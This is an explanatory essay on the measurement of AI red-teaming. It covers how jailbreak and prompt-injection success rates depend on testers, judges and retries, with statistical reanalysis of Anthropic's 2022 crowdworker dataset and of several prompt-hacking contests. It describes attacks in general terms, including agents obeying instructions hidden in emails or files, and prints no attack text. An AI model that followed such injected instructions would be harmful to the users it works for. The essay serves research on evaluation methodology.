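# How much red-team results depend on who does the testing

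## What a red-team result measures

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out what harmful behavior an adversary could get from it. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues trace the practice to military war games, where a red team played the enemy and looked for weaknesses in a plan, and then to cybersecurity, where red teams stage break-ins. Red teaming a language model mostly involves sending it messages and examining its replies. The tester may be a crowdworker, a contest entrant, a specialist, or another AI model running unattended.

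A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on all or nearly all of a list of forbidden requests. In both cases the attacker is the user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file. An AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending messages or editing files) reads them and acts against the user's wishes.

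A judge then decides whether each attack worked. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for phrases of refusal, or another language model with a scoring guide. The share of attacks judged successful is the attack success rate, the usual headline figure. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found this rate in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed.

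An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of attack goals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that most jailbreak papers report the share of goals achieved, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. A tester who tries ten times to get one forbidden answer, and first succeeds on the tenth, has succeeded in 10% of attempts and 100% of goals.

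What counts as an attempt also varies. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people attacked language models for about 45 minutes each and made 82 attempts in total. Each attempt was a whole conversation, from 1 to 26 turns long. The judges counted 52 attempts as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous, so the success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts are treated as failures and 80% if they are treated as successes.

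### What goes into the number

A red-team success rate depends partly on the model, and sometimes the model makes an enormous difference. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking each one. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest.

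The task can affect the result about as much as the tester does. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer's reassuring figure for one kind of request can therefore be accurate even when people on social media post genuine, embarrassing answers to another kind.

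Results also depend on how many times the tester tries. VentureBeat reviewed the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a prompt-injection attack got through 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment, the attack failed on all 200 tries. If every try against the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 99.7% chance of getting through within 30 tries. Since 200 tries reached only 78.6%, the 17.8% must be an average over some cases where the attack succeeds quickly and others where it hardly ever does.

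Testers can raise their success rate without any more skill by making more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, which had sent them unaltered to a Llama 2 model and recorded a 31% success rate with one reply each. They drew 50 replies per request at a high-randomness setting, counted a request as successful if any reply passed, and got 83%. The increase did not come from greater skill at attacking, but it was not due to repetition alone, because the judge and settings also differed.

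The same target can look nearly indefensible or fairly sturdy depending on who attacks it. This is clearest when everything else is held constant. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four AI models attack identical copies of a deliberately insecure server, 100 runs each, with the same prompt. The target was an ordinary server, but the same reasoning applies when the target is an AI model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fully compromised the server in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. Service outages cut short Claude's other 39 runs, so its figure understates how well it can attack.

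Testers also work from instructions, which differ between exercises. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which the instructions and the set-up around them vary, including the expertise asked of testers, their pay and the time they had, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then kept one AI attacker fixed and changed only its instructions. Its attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Because the examples came with particular source texts, other features of the wording may explain some of that gap.

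The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion. Wan and colleagues gave identical model outputs to eight automated judges. On the same 520 replies from a Llama-3 model, one judge gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. On 520 replies from a Llama-2 model, the same two judges gave 4.4% and 3.5%, so they disagree about which model is weaker. One of the researchers labeled all the replies by hand and found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

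The last factor is chance. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a message once and comply with it the next time. The choice of test prompts adds further chance variation, even if the model's output isn't random. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 42% to 58%. They also ran one attack on one model under several reasonable technical configurations, of the kind papers often don't report, and the success rate varied between 71% and 85%.

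### Three ways to repeat a result

Someone who doubts a red-team result can resend the same attack, ask the same tester to attack again, or repeat the whole exercise with new testers. People call all three "reproducing the result", but a finding can pass one check and fail another.

The rerun rate is the share of successful attacks that succeed again when someone resends them unchanged to the same model. It is often well below 100%. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a jailbreak that worked in 5 out of 10 tries, although its method had a published success rate of 80%. Part of the instability comes from the judge that labels responses as harmful. When they required ten "harmful" verdicts in a row instead of one, measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but this drop disappeared when they made the judge deterministic. These figures are rough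 because the test set had only ten prompts.

Resending the same attacks works well for before-and-after questions about one model, such as whether an update closed a known hole, but it can easily mislead when used to compare two models. A collection of attacks that testers built against model A necessarily includes attacks that beat A. Resending them to model B will make B look good only because nobody was trying to break B.

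Repeating a test with the same tester measures how consistent that tester is. Erdem ran each attacker a hundred times. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in 56 of its runs, so whether it looked strong or useless in a single run would have been roughly a coin flip. Earlier studies of AI attackers typically made between one and ten runs. Repeated attacks by one tester can be used to compare models, because the tester's skill is the same for each, but they don't show how a different tester would do. Human testers also learn as they go, so the second model they attack faces a better tester, and a careful study varies the order. An AI attacker can start each run with no memory of the last.

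The only way to test whether a result reflects the model more than the testers is to have a new group repeat the whole process, from recruitment and instructions to attacks and judging. Readers assume the result would hold up whenever they compare one laboratory's success rate with another's, or this year's with last year's, since the testers have usually changed. The tasks, the success criterion and the counting rule must also match. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an early survey of the practice, reported that a team's makeup and resources shaped what it found, and that no standard existed for reporting either. Outsiders therefore lack the details they need to repeat a test.

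### Prolific testers and skilled testers

Suppose one tester succeeds in 10 of 200 attempts and another succeeds in 9 of 12. They have about the same number of successes, but their skill, meaning the chance of success per attempt, is very different, at 5% and 75%. Pooling all the attempts gives a success rate of 9%, which describes the attempts, while averaging the two testers' rates gives 40%, which describes the testers. Anyone who reports only "the" success rate has chosen between these, perhaps without noticing.

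A few people may make most of the attempts in a dataset while succeeding no more often than anyone else. Their habits and favorite topics then fill the data, but the success rate barely changes. If everyone instead makes a similar number of attempts but a few people account for most of the successes, the rate depends heavily on whether those people took part. Averages can't distinguish these cases. The stereotyping study's mean of 4.1 attempts and 2.6 successes per person could come from twenty equally able people or from a few experts among many who struggled. Researchers need records that identify each tester, such as those in Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker dataset.

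### Average results and best-attacker results

Some exercises measure how often attacks succeed across a group, while others test whether anyone can succeed or how much work the best attacker needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a result of each type. It reports a score on an external prompt-injection benchmark, the company's best to date, and states that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak".

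Tester skill affects the average success rate and the best-attacker result differently. If 100 novices each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the average success rate is 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 10%. Adding one expert with a 50% chance raises the average to only 0.6%, but raises the chance that somebody finds the jailbreak to 55%. Adding another 100 novices instead would leave the average unchanged and raise the chance that somebody finds it to 18%. The average depends on how skilled the testers are in general and on who makes the most attempts. The best-attacker result depends on the top one or two testers, and also on the number of testers, since a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional or lucky.

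"Nobody broke it" means little without an account of who tried and for how long. One remedy is to report how much money or effort an attack takes. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Such measures are more informative than a yes or no, but they depend on the particular experts, and a more gifted one might need half the money or effort.

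### The share of variation that lies between testers

Tester variance is the part of the variation in results that comes from differences between testers, with the model and the task held fixed. The usual way to express it is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between groups as opposed to within them:

intraclass correlation = variance between testers ÷ (variance between testers + variance within testers)

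The statistic is zero when all testers are equally good and their results differ only by luck. It is one when each tester either always succeeds or always fails, so you can predict the outcome from who attacked. AI evaluators already use the statistic with other groupings. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) groups results by test question. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the choice of scenario accounted for between almost none and 31% of the variance.

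In this invented example, three testers each make 20 attempts at the same task on each of two models. For simplicity, the percentages are the testers' true chances of success.

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester A | 10% | 10% |
| Tester B | 30% | 10% |
| Tester C | 80% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 20% |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.36 | 0.125 |

For model X, the testers' rates differ from their average of 40% by 30, 10 and 40 percentage points. The variance between testers is the average of the squared gaps (0.3², 0.1² and 0.4²), or 0.087. A single yes-or-no attempt with an overall rate of 40% has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Since 0.087 / 0.24 is 0.36, about a third of the variation in single attempts on model X lies between testers, and the rest is luck within each tester's own attempts. With real data the true chances are unknown, and researchers typically estimate the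 between-tester part by fitting a statistical model with a random intercept, which gives each tester a personal baseline.

In this example, model Y is safer than model X, and no tester succeeds more often against Y than against X. But if X's developer had hired only tester A and Y's developer only tester C, the published rates would be 10% for X and 40% for Y, making X look safer.

An intraclass correlation for single attempts can be misleadingly small, because one attempt is mostly noise. Averaging over 20 attempts removes most of that noise but keeps the differences in skill between testers. In the table, testers account for 36% of the variance in single attempts on model X but about 92% of the variance in 20-attempt averages.

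The same fact limits how much a large number of attempts can prove. The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would give the same precision as the actual clustered attempts. With *m* attempts from each tester, it is roughly the total number of attempts divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the intraclass correlation. For model X, this is 60 ÷ 7.9, or about 8. Another thousand attempts from each of the same three testers would barely raise it, but adding three new testers with 20 attempts each would double it.

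## Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker dataset

In August 2022, Anthropic released a dataset of 38,961 attacks on its language models, each labeled with a number that identifies the worker who made it. The company had paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make these attacks over the preceding months. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the exercise. The models are long obsolete and the attacks' success rates are only of historical interest, but the records still show how unevenly a paid group divides the work and how much its members differ from one another.

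### The task and the models

Each attempt was one conversation with an AI assistant. Anthropic instructed workers to "make the AI behave badly", listed a few sample topics and otherwise left them free. (Feffer and colleagues later reused these instructions in their experiment with an AI attacker.) Before starting, workers wrote a short description of their plan. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic left workers to decide what counted as "harmful". Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

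Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or less than $2 an attack. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

The assistant was one of twelve models, made up of four types in three sizes each. The plain model was given one example conversation, just enough to make it behave like an assistant. The prompted model was given fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The rejection-sampling model generated sixteen replies, and a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful. The last type was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here meaning it was trained to get high scores from the scoring model. The attacks were distributed across the twelve models as follows, with size in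 billions of parameters.

| Size | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received 46% of all attacks because Anthropic used those conversations to train the scoring model. About 70% of attacks targeted models with no defense beyond a prompt, so a success rate for the whole dataset mostly reflects attacks on weakly defended models.

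Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they had, so good testers couldn't choose the models they found easiest to attack. But the randomization can't have covered all twelve models from the start. The rejection-sampling and RLHF models depended on the scoring model, which Anthropic could train only after workers had attacked the prompted model many times. Anyone who stayed on for the later models had more practice, which would make those safer models seem somewhat less resistant to attack than they were. The released data doesn't include dates, so outsiders can't easily check for this effect.

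### Two measures that disagreed about size

After each conversation, the worker rated its success from 0 to 4. The ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, and workers reported success about 35% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues also ran the scoring model on every reply in the conversation and kept the lowest score, which belonged to the most harmful reply.

On both measures, the rejection-sampling models were hard to attack, although the researchers thought these models often stayed harmless by being evasive. Both measures also showed little difference between the plain and prompted models. The workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of model size for any type. On the automated score, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three types showed no trend with size.

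The paper's best-known finding, that RLHF models get harder to red team as they get larger, therefore rests on the automated score alone. This weakens the finding, because RLHF had trained those models to do well on this kind of score. Each RLHF model also learned from a scoring model of its own size, so the larger ones may partly have become better at earning the score. The workers' ratings don't have this problem and showed no trend, but they are noisy, and noise can hide a real trend. Together, the two results leave the question more open than the paper's abstract suggests.

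The automated score wasn't independent of the testers either. The scoring model learned what counts as harmful from the workers' choices between pairs of replies, and the busiest workers made most of those choices. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language datasets in which a few people had also written most of the examples. Models trained on these datasets could recognize the most productive contributors, and often did worse on examples from people whose work wasn't in the training set. Nobody seems to have checked whether Anthropic's scoring model had the same weakness.

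### How far people agreed on what succeeded

To find out how subjective the workers' ratings were, Ganguli and colleagues took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model. Three reviewers read each transcript and rated the attack's success on the same five-point scale. The researchers then measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

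kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Among the three reviewers and the worker who made the attack, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (a rating of 3 or 4) or failure, and reached 0.55 without the attacker's own rating. The paper calls this "poor to fair agreement".

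If each rater called 35% of attacks successful, which was the workers' own overall rate, two raters judging at random would agree on about 55% of transcripts. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they agreed on about 77%, and a kappa of 0.55 that they agreed on about 80%. They would therefore disagree on about one attack in every four or five, even though the question was yes-or-no.

Agreement rose when the researchers excluded the attacker's rating, which suggests that workers judged their own attacks by a slightly different standard than the reviewers did. They may have been generous to themselves, or known better than the reviewers what they were trying to get.

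Some of the disagreement probably came from a lack of subject knowledge. Workers asked the model for help with explosives and drugs, and Anthropic didn't know whether they could tell if the answers would work. A written definition of harm wouldn't fully solve this problem. Wan and colleagues labeled replies under a detailed guideline in 2026 and found that an annotator might still find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible.

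The judge's background can matter too. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study, found that in-group annotators judged 50% of dialogues to break the hate-speech rule, compared with 40% for out-group annotators. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference small enough to be chance.

### A few people did most of the work

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging over 600 each, while the remaining workers averaged fewer than 30. Any exercise that lets people attack as often as they like can become this lopsided, including the public arenas that the company Gray Swan ran in 2025 and 2026.

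Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers wrote a template sentence and submitted it repeatedly with different words filled in, without much thought about whether the attacks worked. They point out that Mechanical Turk's piece-rate pay encourages this, because workers earn more by finishing more sets per hour. The dataset therefore contains many near-duplicates. Three hundred attacks from one template mostly test a single idea, so that worker's success rate is mainly the template's success rate.

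In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated how much each worker tended to raise or lower the automated score, and plotted the estimates with 95% confidence intervals. Some workers were clearly more effective than average and others clearly less. The paper doesn't report whether the 50 busiest workers were among the better ones, so it isn't clear whether the skew affected the average success rate.

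The paper also doesn't explain why some workers did better. Only 115 of the 324 workers filled in a demographic survey, and Anthropic collected it anonymously, so nobody can link the answers to the attacks.

Despite its size, the released dataset lacks some types of successful attack that Anthropic's own staff found when they attacked the models informally, including a whole class that worked on the RLHF models. The crowdworkers also never tried to get harmful computer code from the models, although the models had been trained partly on code. The researchers suspected that domain experts might have tried this.

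### The random-intercept analysis

These differences in ability could have distorted the comparison between models if the best workers happened to get the RLHF models more often. Random assignment makes a large imbalance less likely, but it balances people less reliably when 50 of them do most of the work. In an appendix, Ganguli and colleagues therefore fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same people. In words, it is:

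outcome = overall average + worker's baseline + plan's harmfulness + platform + model size + model type + (size × type) + chance

They fitted it once with the worker's rating as the outcome and once with the automated score. The terms do the following:

- The worker's baseline is the random intercept. It shifts the prediction up or down by the same amount for every attack that worker made, whichever model was the target.
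- The plan's harmfulness is the automated score of the description the worker wrote beforehand. It is there because some workers went after nastier goals than others. It is a rough measure, since the scoring model had learned from AI replies and here had to rate human writing.
- The platform term is 1 for Mechanical Turk and 0 for Upwork. The researchers had no reason to expect a difference, and with only 17 people from Upwork they could not have measured one precisely.
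- The size and type terms capture how results change with a model's size and with its type.
- The size × type terms let size matter more for one type than for another. Without them, the analysis could not show RLHF models improving with scale while the others stayed flat.

The paper describes the random intercept as "a dummy encoding", which would mean a separate number for each worker, estimated independently. A random intercept instead treats the workers' baselines as draws from a bell curve and pulls each estimate toward the average, most strongly for workers with few attempts, whose results depend more on luck. If workers accounted for 5% of the variance, the estimate for someone with five attempts would keep only about a fifth of their measured gap from the average, while the estimate for someone with 600 would keep 97% of it.

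After fitting the model, the researchers examined the coefficients for size and type and concluded that their main results still held. This is reasonable evidence that the differences between model types didn't come from an unlucky allocation of strong and weak testers, but it is hard to conclude more because the paper doesn't print the coefficients. It also doesn't report the variance between testers or within them. The study was the most detailed published at the time, and it shows that testers differed, but readers can't calculate the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that came from differences between testers.

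A worker's baseline also reflects factors other than skill. When the outcome is the worker's own rating, the baseline can't distinguish a skilled attacker from one who rates their own attacks generously. It also depends on topic. According to Anthropic's short policy summary of the project, workers judged attacks about misinformation more successful than attacks about digital piracy, so a worker who always chose misinformation would seem more skilled than one who always chose piracy. The term for the plan's harmfulness only partly corrects for this, because a topic's harmfulness doesn't determine how easy it is to attack successfully.

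### What a random intercept misses

A random intercept assumes that a worker's advantage is the same against every model. This isn't true of the three invented testers from the previous section, whose results dropped by 0, 20 and 40 percentage points when they switched from model X to model Y. A random-intercept model would estimate a 20-point drop for all three and treat the differences between them as chance.

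The model's estimate of the average drop is still right, but its uncertainty is too small. With enough attempts from these three people, the margin of error around the 20 points would shrink almost to zero, yet three new testers might easily show an average drop of 10 or 30. The spread between testers alone gives a standard error of about 12 points, which more attempts from the same three can't reduce.

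The usual remedy is a random slope, which lets the effect of switching models differ from tester to tester. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, used simulations to measure how leaving it out affects the rate of false positives. Each simulated study had 24 people in two groups, who each responded several times under two conditions. The two groups reacted to the conditions in the same way on average, so a test at the usual 5% level should have given a false positive in 5% of studies. With only a random intercept, the rate was 17% when each person responded four times per condition and 40% when each responded sixteen times. Adding the slope lowered it to about 6%.

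Barr's advice applies directly to Anthropic's main finding, that size helps RLHF models and no others. That finding is an interaction between model size and model type, and Barr recommends random slopes for testing such interactions when the same people work under several conditions. His percentages don't apply here, because his design was different and nobody has measured how much the workers' slopes varied. But the error he found grew with the number of repeats per person, and Anthropic's busiest workers had hundreds.

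A worker's skill could have been specific to one type of model. The attacks that Anthropic's staff found against the RLHF models exploited those models' eagerness to help. A worker who used the same approach would have done very well against the RLHF models and perhaps only average against the others, and a single baseline would have averaged the two. Leaving out random slopes is common. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* notes that ecologists rarely fit them either, despite growing evidence that they should.

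### How much information the attacks carry

Clustering by tester also reduces what the 38,961 attacks can show about success rates in general. The previous section gave a formula for the effective sample size when everyone makes the same number of attempts. When they don't, the formula becomes:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + *r*(*n* · Σ*w*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of attacks, *r* is the intraclass correlation, and *w* is each worker's share of the attacks. The sum of the squared shares, Σ*w*², rises as the work becomes more concentrated. The formula comes from medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) give an equivalent version in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, and explain that using the average cluster size instead makes a study look more precise than it is.

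Suppose that 50 of the 324 workers in Anthropic's dataset made 80% of the attacks, split equally, and the other 274 made the remaining 20%, also split equally. Each of the 50 then has a share of 0.016, and each of the others about 0.00073. The squared shares add up to about 0.0129. One divided by that is about 77, so the 324 workers are equivalent to about 77 equally busy ones. The true number is probably lower, because the 50 busiest workers surely didn't all make the same number of attacks, and any inequality among them raises the sum of squared shares.

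The value of *r* has to be an assumption, since the paper doesn't report it. At 0.05, the formula gives 38,961 ÷ 26.2, or about 1,500 independent attacks. Other values give very different answers:

| Assumed *r* | Effective attacks, with the skew | Effective attacks, if all 324 had worked equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 6,460 | 17,770 |
| 0.05 | 1,490 | 5,600 |
| 0.10 | 760 | 3,010 |
| 0.255 | 300 | 1,240 |

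Evidence from other fields doesn't settle which row is right. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* cites a review of primary care studies in which the median intraclass correlation was 0.01, and a review of surgical trials in which 44% were above 0.05. Surgery may be the better comparison, since skill presumably matters more there. The last row uses the intraclass correlation of 0.255 that *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) found among human cyber attackers. But that study measured how often people used various techniques, which could vary between people much more than success does. 0.05 is therefore a moderate guess, and the true value could be several times higher or lower.

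With *r* at 0.05, the margin of error on the workers' 35% success rate is about 2.4 percentage points. Treating every attack as independent would give only 0.5 points. Understating uncertainty in this way is a known problem in AI testing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites earlier work in which allowing for repeated answers to the same test question more than tripled the standard error.

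If each worker's share of the attacks and *r* stay the same, the effective sample size can't exceed about 1,545, no matter how many attacks the workers make. Anthropic could have learned more about the general success rate by capping each worker's attempts and spending the money on recruiting more workers.

Comparisons between models lose much less precision if the same workers attack both. A strong tester raises the success rate against each model, and most of that advantage cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) gives the equivalent result for medical trials run in several hospitals. In one example, 343 patients are spread over ten hospitals, with an intraclass correlation of 0.10. If every hospital has a similar mix of the two groups being compared, the comparison is as precise as one with about 377 independent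 patients. If each hospital contains only one of the groups, that number falls to about 80. The second case corresponds to a red-team exercise in which each model has its own testers, as happens when readers compare one company's red-team results with another's.

The exercise was probably much closer to the favorable case, because Anthropic assigned workers to models at random. How close depends on how evenly each worker's attacks were spread over the twelve models, which anyone can count from the released data. Vierron and Giraudeau's calculation also assumes that a tester's advantage carries over fully from one model to another. If it doesn't, the number of testers limits the comparison, as it did for the three invented testers.

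### What later researchers did with the data

The release contains nearly everything needed to measure *r* instead of assuming it: the worker's number, the model's type and size, the worker's rating and the automated score. The worker numbers run from 0 to 318, so they cover at most 319 people, five fewer than the paper's 324. A researcher could refit the appendix model, add random slopes, and check whether the busiest workers were also the most effective. No published study seems to have done so.

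Later work has mostly used the transcripts without considering who wrote them. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) analyzed them by category of harm, and *STAR* compared them with its own dialogues by theme. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* audited the content of a companion Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and found problems with its quality and underlying concepts.

The crowdworkers' attacks are also now used as a fixed benchmark. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford, sends prompts from the transcripts to current models and has a classifier judge the answers. AIMS, a Stanford site that collects such results, lists 995 prompts and 81 models, and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. A high score is weak evidence of robustness because the attacks weren't aimed at the models being tested and have been public for four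 years.

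## Prompt-hacking contests and the separation of skill from difficulty

Anthropic's crowdworkers chose their own goals, so a worker with a high success rate may have been skilled or may have picked easy goals. Contests with fixed challenges make it easier to separate the two because everyone faces the same tasks. A task that most people solve is probably easier than one that hardly anyone solves, and someone who solves ten tasks has shown more skill than someone who solves two of the same ten. This assumes that people put equal effort into every task, which contestants rarely do.

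### HackAPrompt

HackAPrompt was an early and very large contest, held in May and June 2023. More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for $37,500 in prizes, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023). Each of the ten challenges was a fixed set of instructions for an ordinary task, such as translation, with a gap for the contestant's text. Contestants tried to make the model abandon the task and print an exact phrase or a hidden key. A program could check the output, so the contest avoided the disagreements over harm that affected Anthropic's exercise. Contestants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or Google's FlanT5-XXL.

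Within a few days, contestants had solved nine of the ten challenges. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution. Thousands of people were trying, so the fact that somebody solved each of the other nine is weak evidence of how those challenges differed in difficulty.

Contestants could test prompts in an online playground before submitting their best ones to the leaderboard. In the playground, 43,295 of 560,161 prompts worked, a success rate of 7.7%. Among the submissions, 34,641 of 41,596 worked, or 83.2%. The challenges and models were the same, and many of the people must have been too. But the playground rate includes every failed draft, while the submissions were mostly finished attacks that their authors had reason to think would work. Pooling the two sets gives 13%, which is close to the playground rate only because the playground has thirteen times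 as many prompts. (The paper's datasheet lists larger totals for both sets, so the researchers presumably left some prompts out when they calculated the rates.)

None of these figures is the share of contestants who succeeded. The paper doesn't report how attempts or successes were distributed among participants, and nobody can work this out for the playground because the organizers didn't record who wrote each prompt. They did link submissions to users, so a researcher could count each user's successful submissions, but that count would leave out the failures during practice, which are the best evidence of how hard each person found each challenge.

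The three models are also difficult to compare because contestants could choose which one to attack. In the playground, 8.5% of prompts worked against FlanT5-XXL, 7.4% against GPT-3 and 7.2% against ChatGPT. These similar rates could hide a real difference in difficulty. The organizers had found ChatGPT harder to attack in tests before the contest and offered double points for beating it, and there was a separate prize for the best attack on FlanT5-XXL. These rewards may have drawn different people to different models, and the challenges they attempted may also have differed.

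The organizers also had to guess in advance how hard each challenge was, scoring it from 1 to 10 based on their own testing. Contestants later said in interviews that the eighth challenge was easy, because it lacked the word filters of the seventh and ninth. Counting attempts does not reliably correct such guesses. The seventh and ninth challenges received a great many prompts because they were hard, while the tenth received few, probably because people gave up.

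### What drop-out does to the figures

In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with eleven tasks. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 entrants registered and 217 were active. Of the active entrants, 213 (98%) solved the introductory task, 74 (34%) solved the final one, and 72 (33%) solved all eleven.

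The 98% is high partly because the researchers counted participants as "active" only if they solved at least one task. Someone who spent a day on the introductory task and then gave up would not count. Among all registrants, 42% solved the introductory task. The paper doesn't say how many of the other 287 registrants tried anything, so the success rate among people who tried that task is somewhere between 42% and 98%.

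For the final task, the paper also reports how many entrants opened it, which allows several different success rates:

| Entrants counted | Number | Solved the final task | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who registered | 504 | 74 | 15% |
| Active entrants | 217 | 74 | 34% |
| Active entrants who opened the final task | 170 | 74 | 44% |
| Entrants who solved at least ten tasks | 124 | 73 | 59% |

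The 47 active entrants who never opened the final task were weaker than those who did, and all of them had solved fewer than ten tasks. Of the 46 other entrants with fewer than ten solves who did open it, only one succeeded. If the 47 had done equally badly, they would have added about one success, raising the rate among all active entrants from the published 34% to 35%. The 34% is therefore probably a fair estimate for this group, while the 44% is too high because many weaker entrants had left.

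The same check isn't possible for the other ten tasks, because the paper gives the number of entrants who opened a task only for the final one. The hardest of the ten had 133 solvers, or 61% of active entrants. Some of the other 39% must have found it too hard, and some may never have tried. Dividing the number of solvers by all active entrants makes a task look harder than it was if many people left before reaching it, while dividing by only those who stayed makes it look easier, since they tend to be more skilled.

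Bozdemir and colleagues describe a split between an elite and a long tail of less experienced players, but skill may be less divided than that. The organizers rated ten of the eleven tasks as easy, and the median active entrant solved ten. When most tasks are easy, many people get full or nearly full marks even if skill follows a bell curve. The number of tasks solved also can't rank the 72 entrants with perfect scores, although the best of them may have been far more skilled than the rest.

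### Scoring attackers and defenses together

In a 2024 contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, contestants wrote the defenses themselves. Each was a set of instructions, with optional filters, meant to stop a model from revealing a secret string. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizers accepted 44 defenses and 65 teams attacked them. At least one team broke each defense, but only 35 of the 65 teams broke any.

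The scoring used the contest results to measure how hard each defense was, so the organizers didn't have to guess. Every defense started with a value of 1 and lost 15% of its current value each time a new team broke it. The organizers multiplied each team's points for breaking a defense by that value, and updated the result as more teams succeeded. If only one team broke a defense, it kept 85% of its points. If fourteen teams did, each kept about 10%. The same results ranked the defenses by how few teams broke them and the attackers by how many hard defenses they broke.

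This rule is simple, but it counts successes regardless of who tried. In the released data, teams attacked defenses in only 1,186 of about 2,860 possible team-defense pairings. A defense that few teams attacked could keep as high a value as one that every team tried and failed to break. A break by the weakest team also lowered a defense's value as much as a break by the strongest, although the weakest team's success is better evidence that the defense was weak.

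As with HackAPrompt, the success rate depends on what is counted. Teams extracted a secret in only 4% of the 137,063 conversations, but they succeeded in 610 of the 1,186 pairings they tried, or 51%.

### The Rasch model

Exam designers have long had to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. One of their standard tools is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Applied to red teaming, it gives each tester a skill and each target a difficulty, and assumes that only the gap between them matters:

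P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

The target may be a model, a task or a combination of the two. When skill equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each unit of skill multiplies the odds of success by *e*, or about 2.7, and each unit of difficulty divides them by the same factor.

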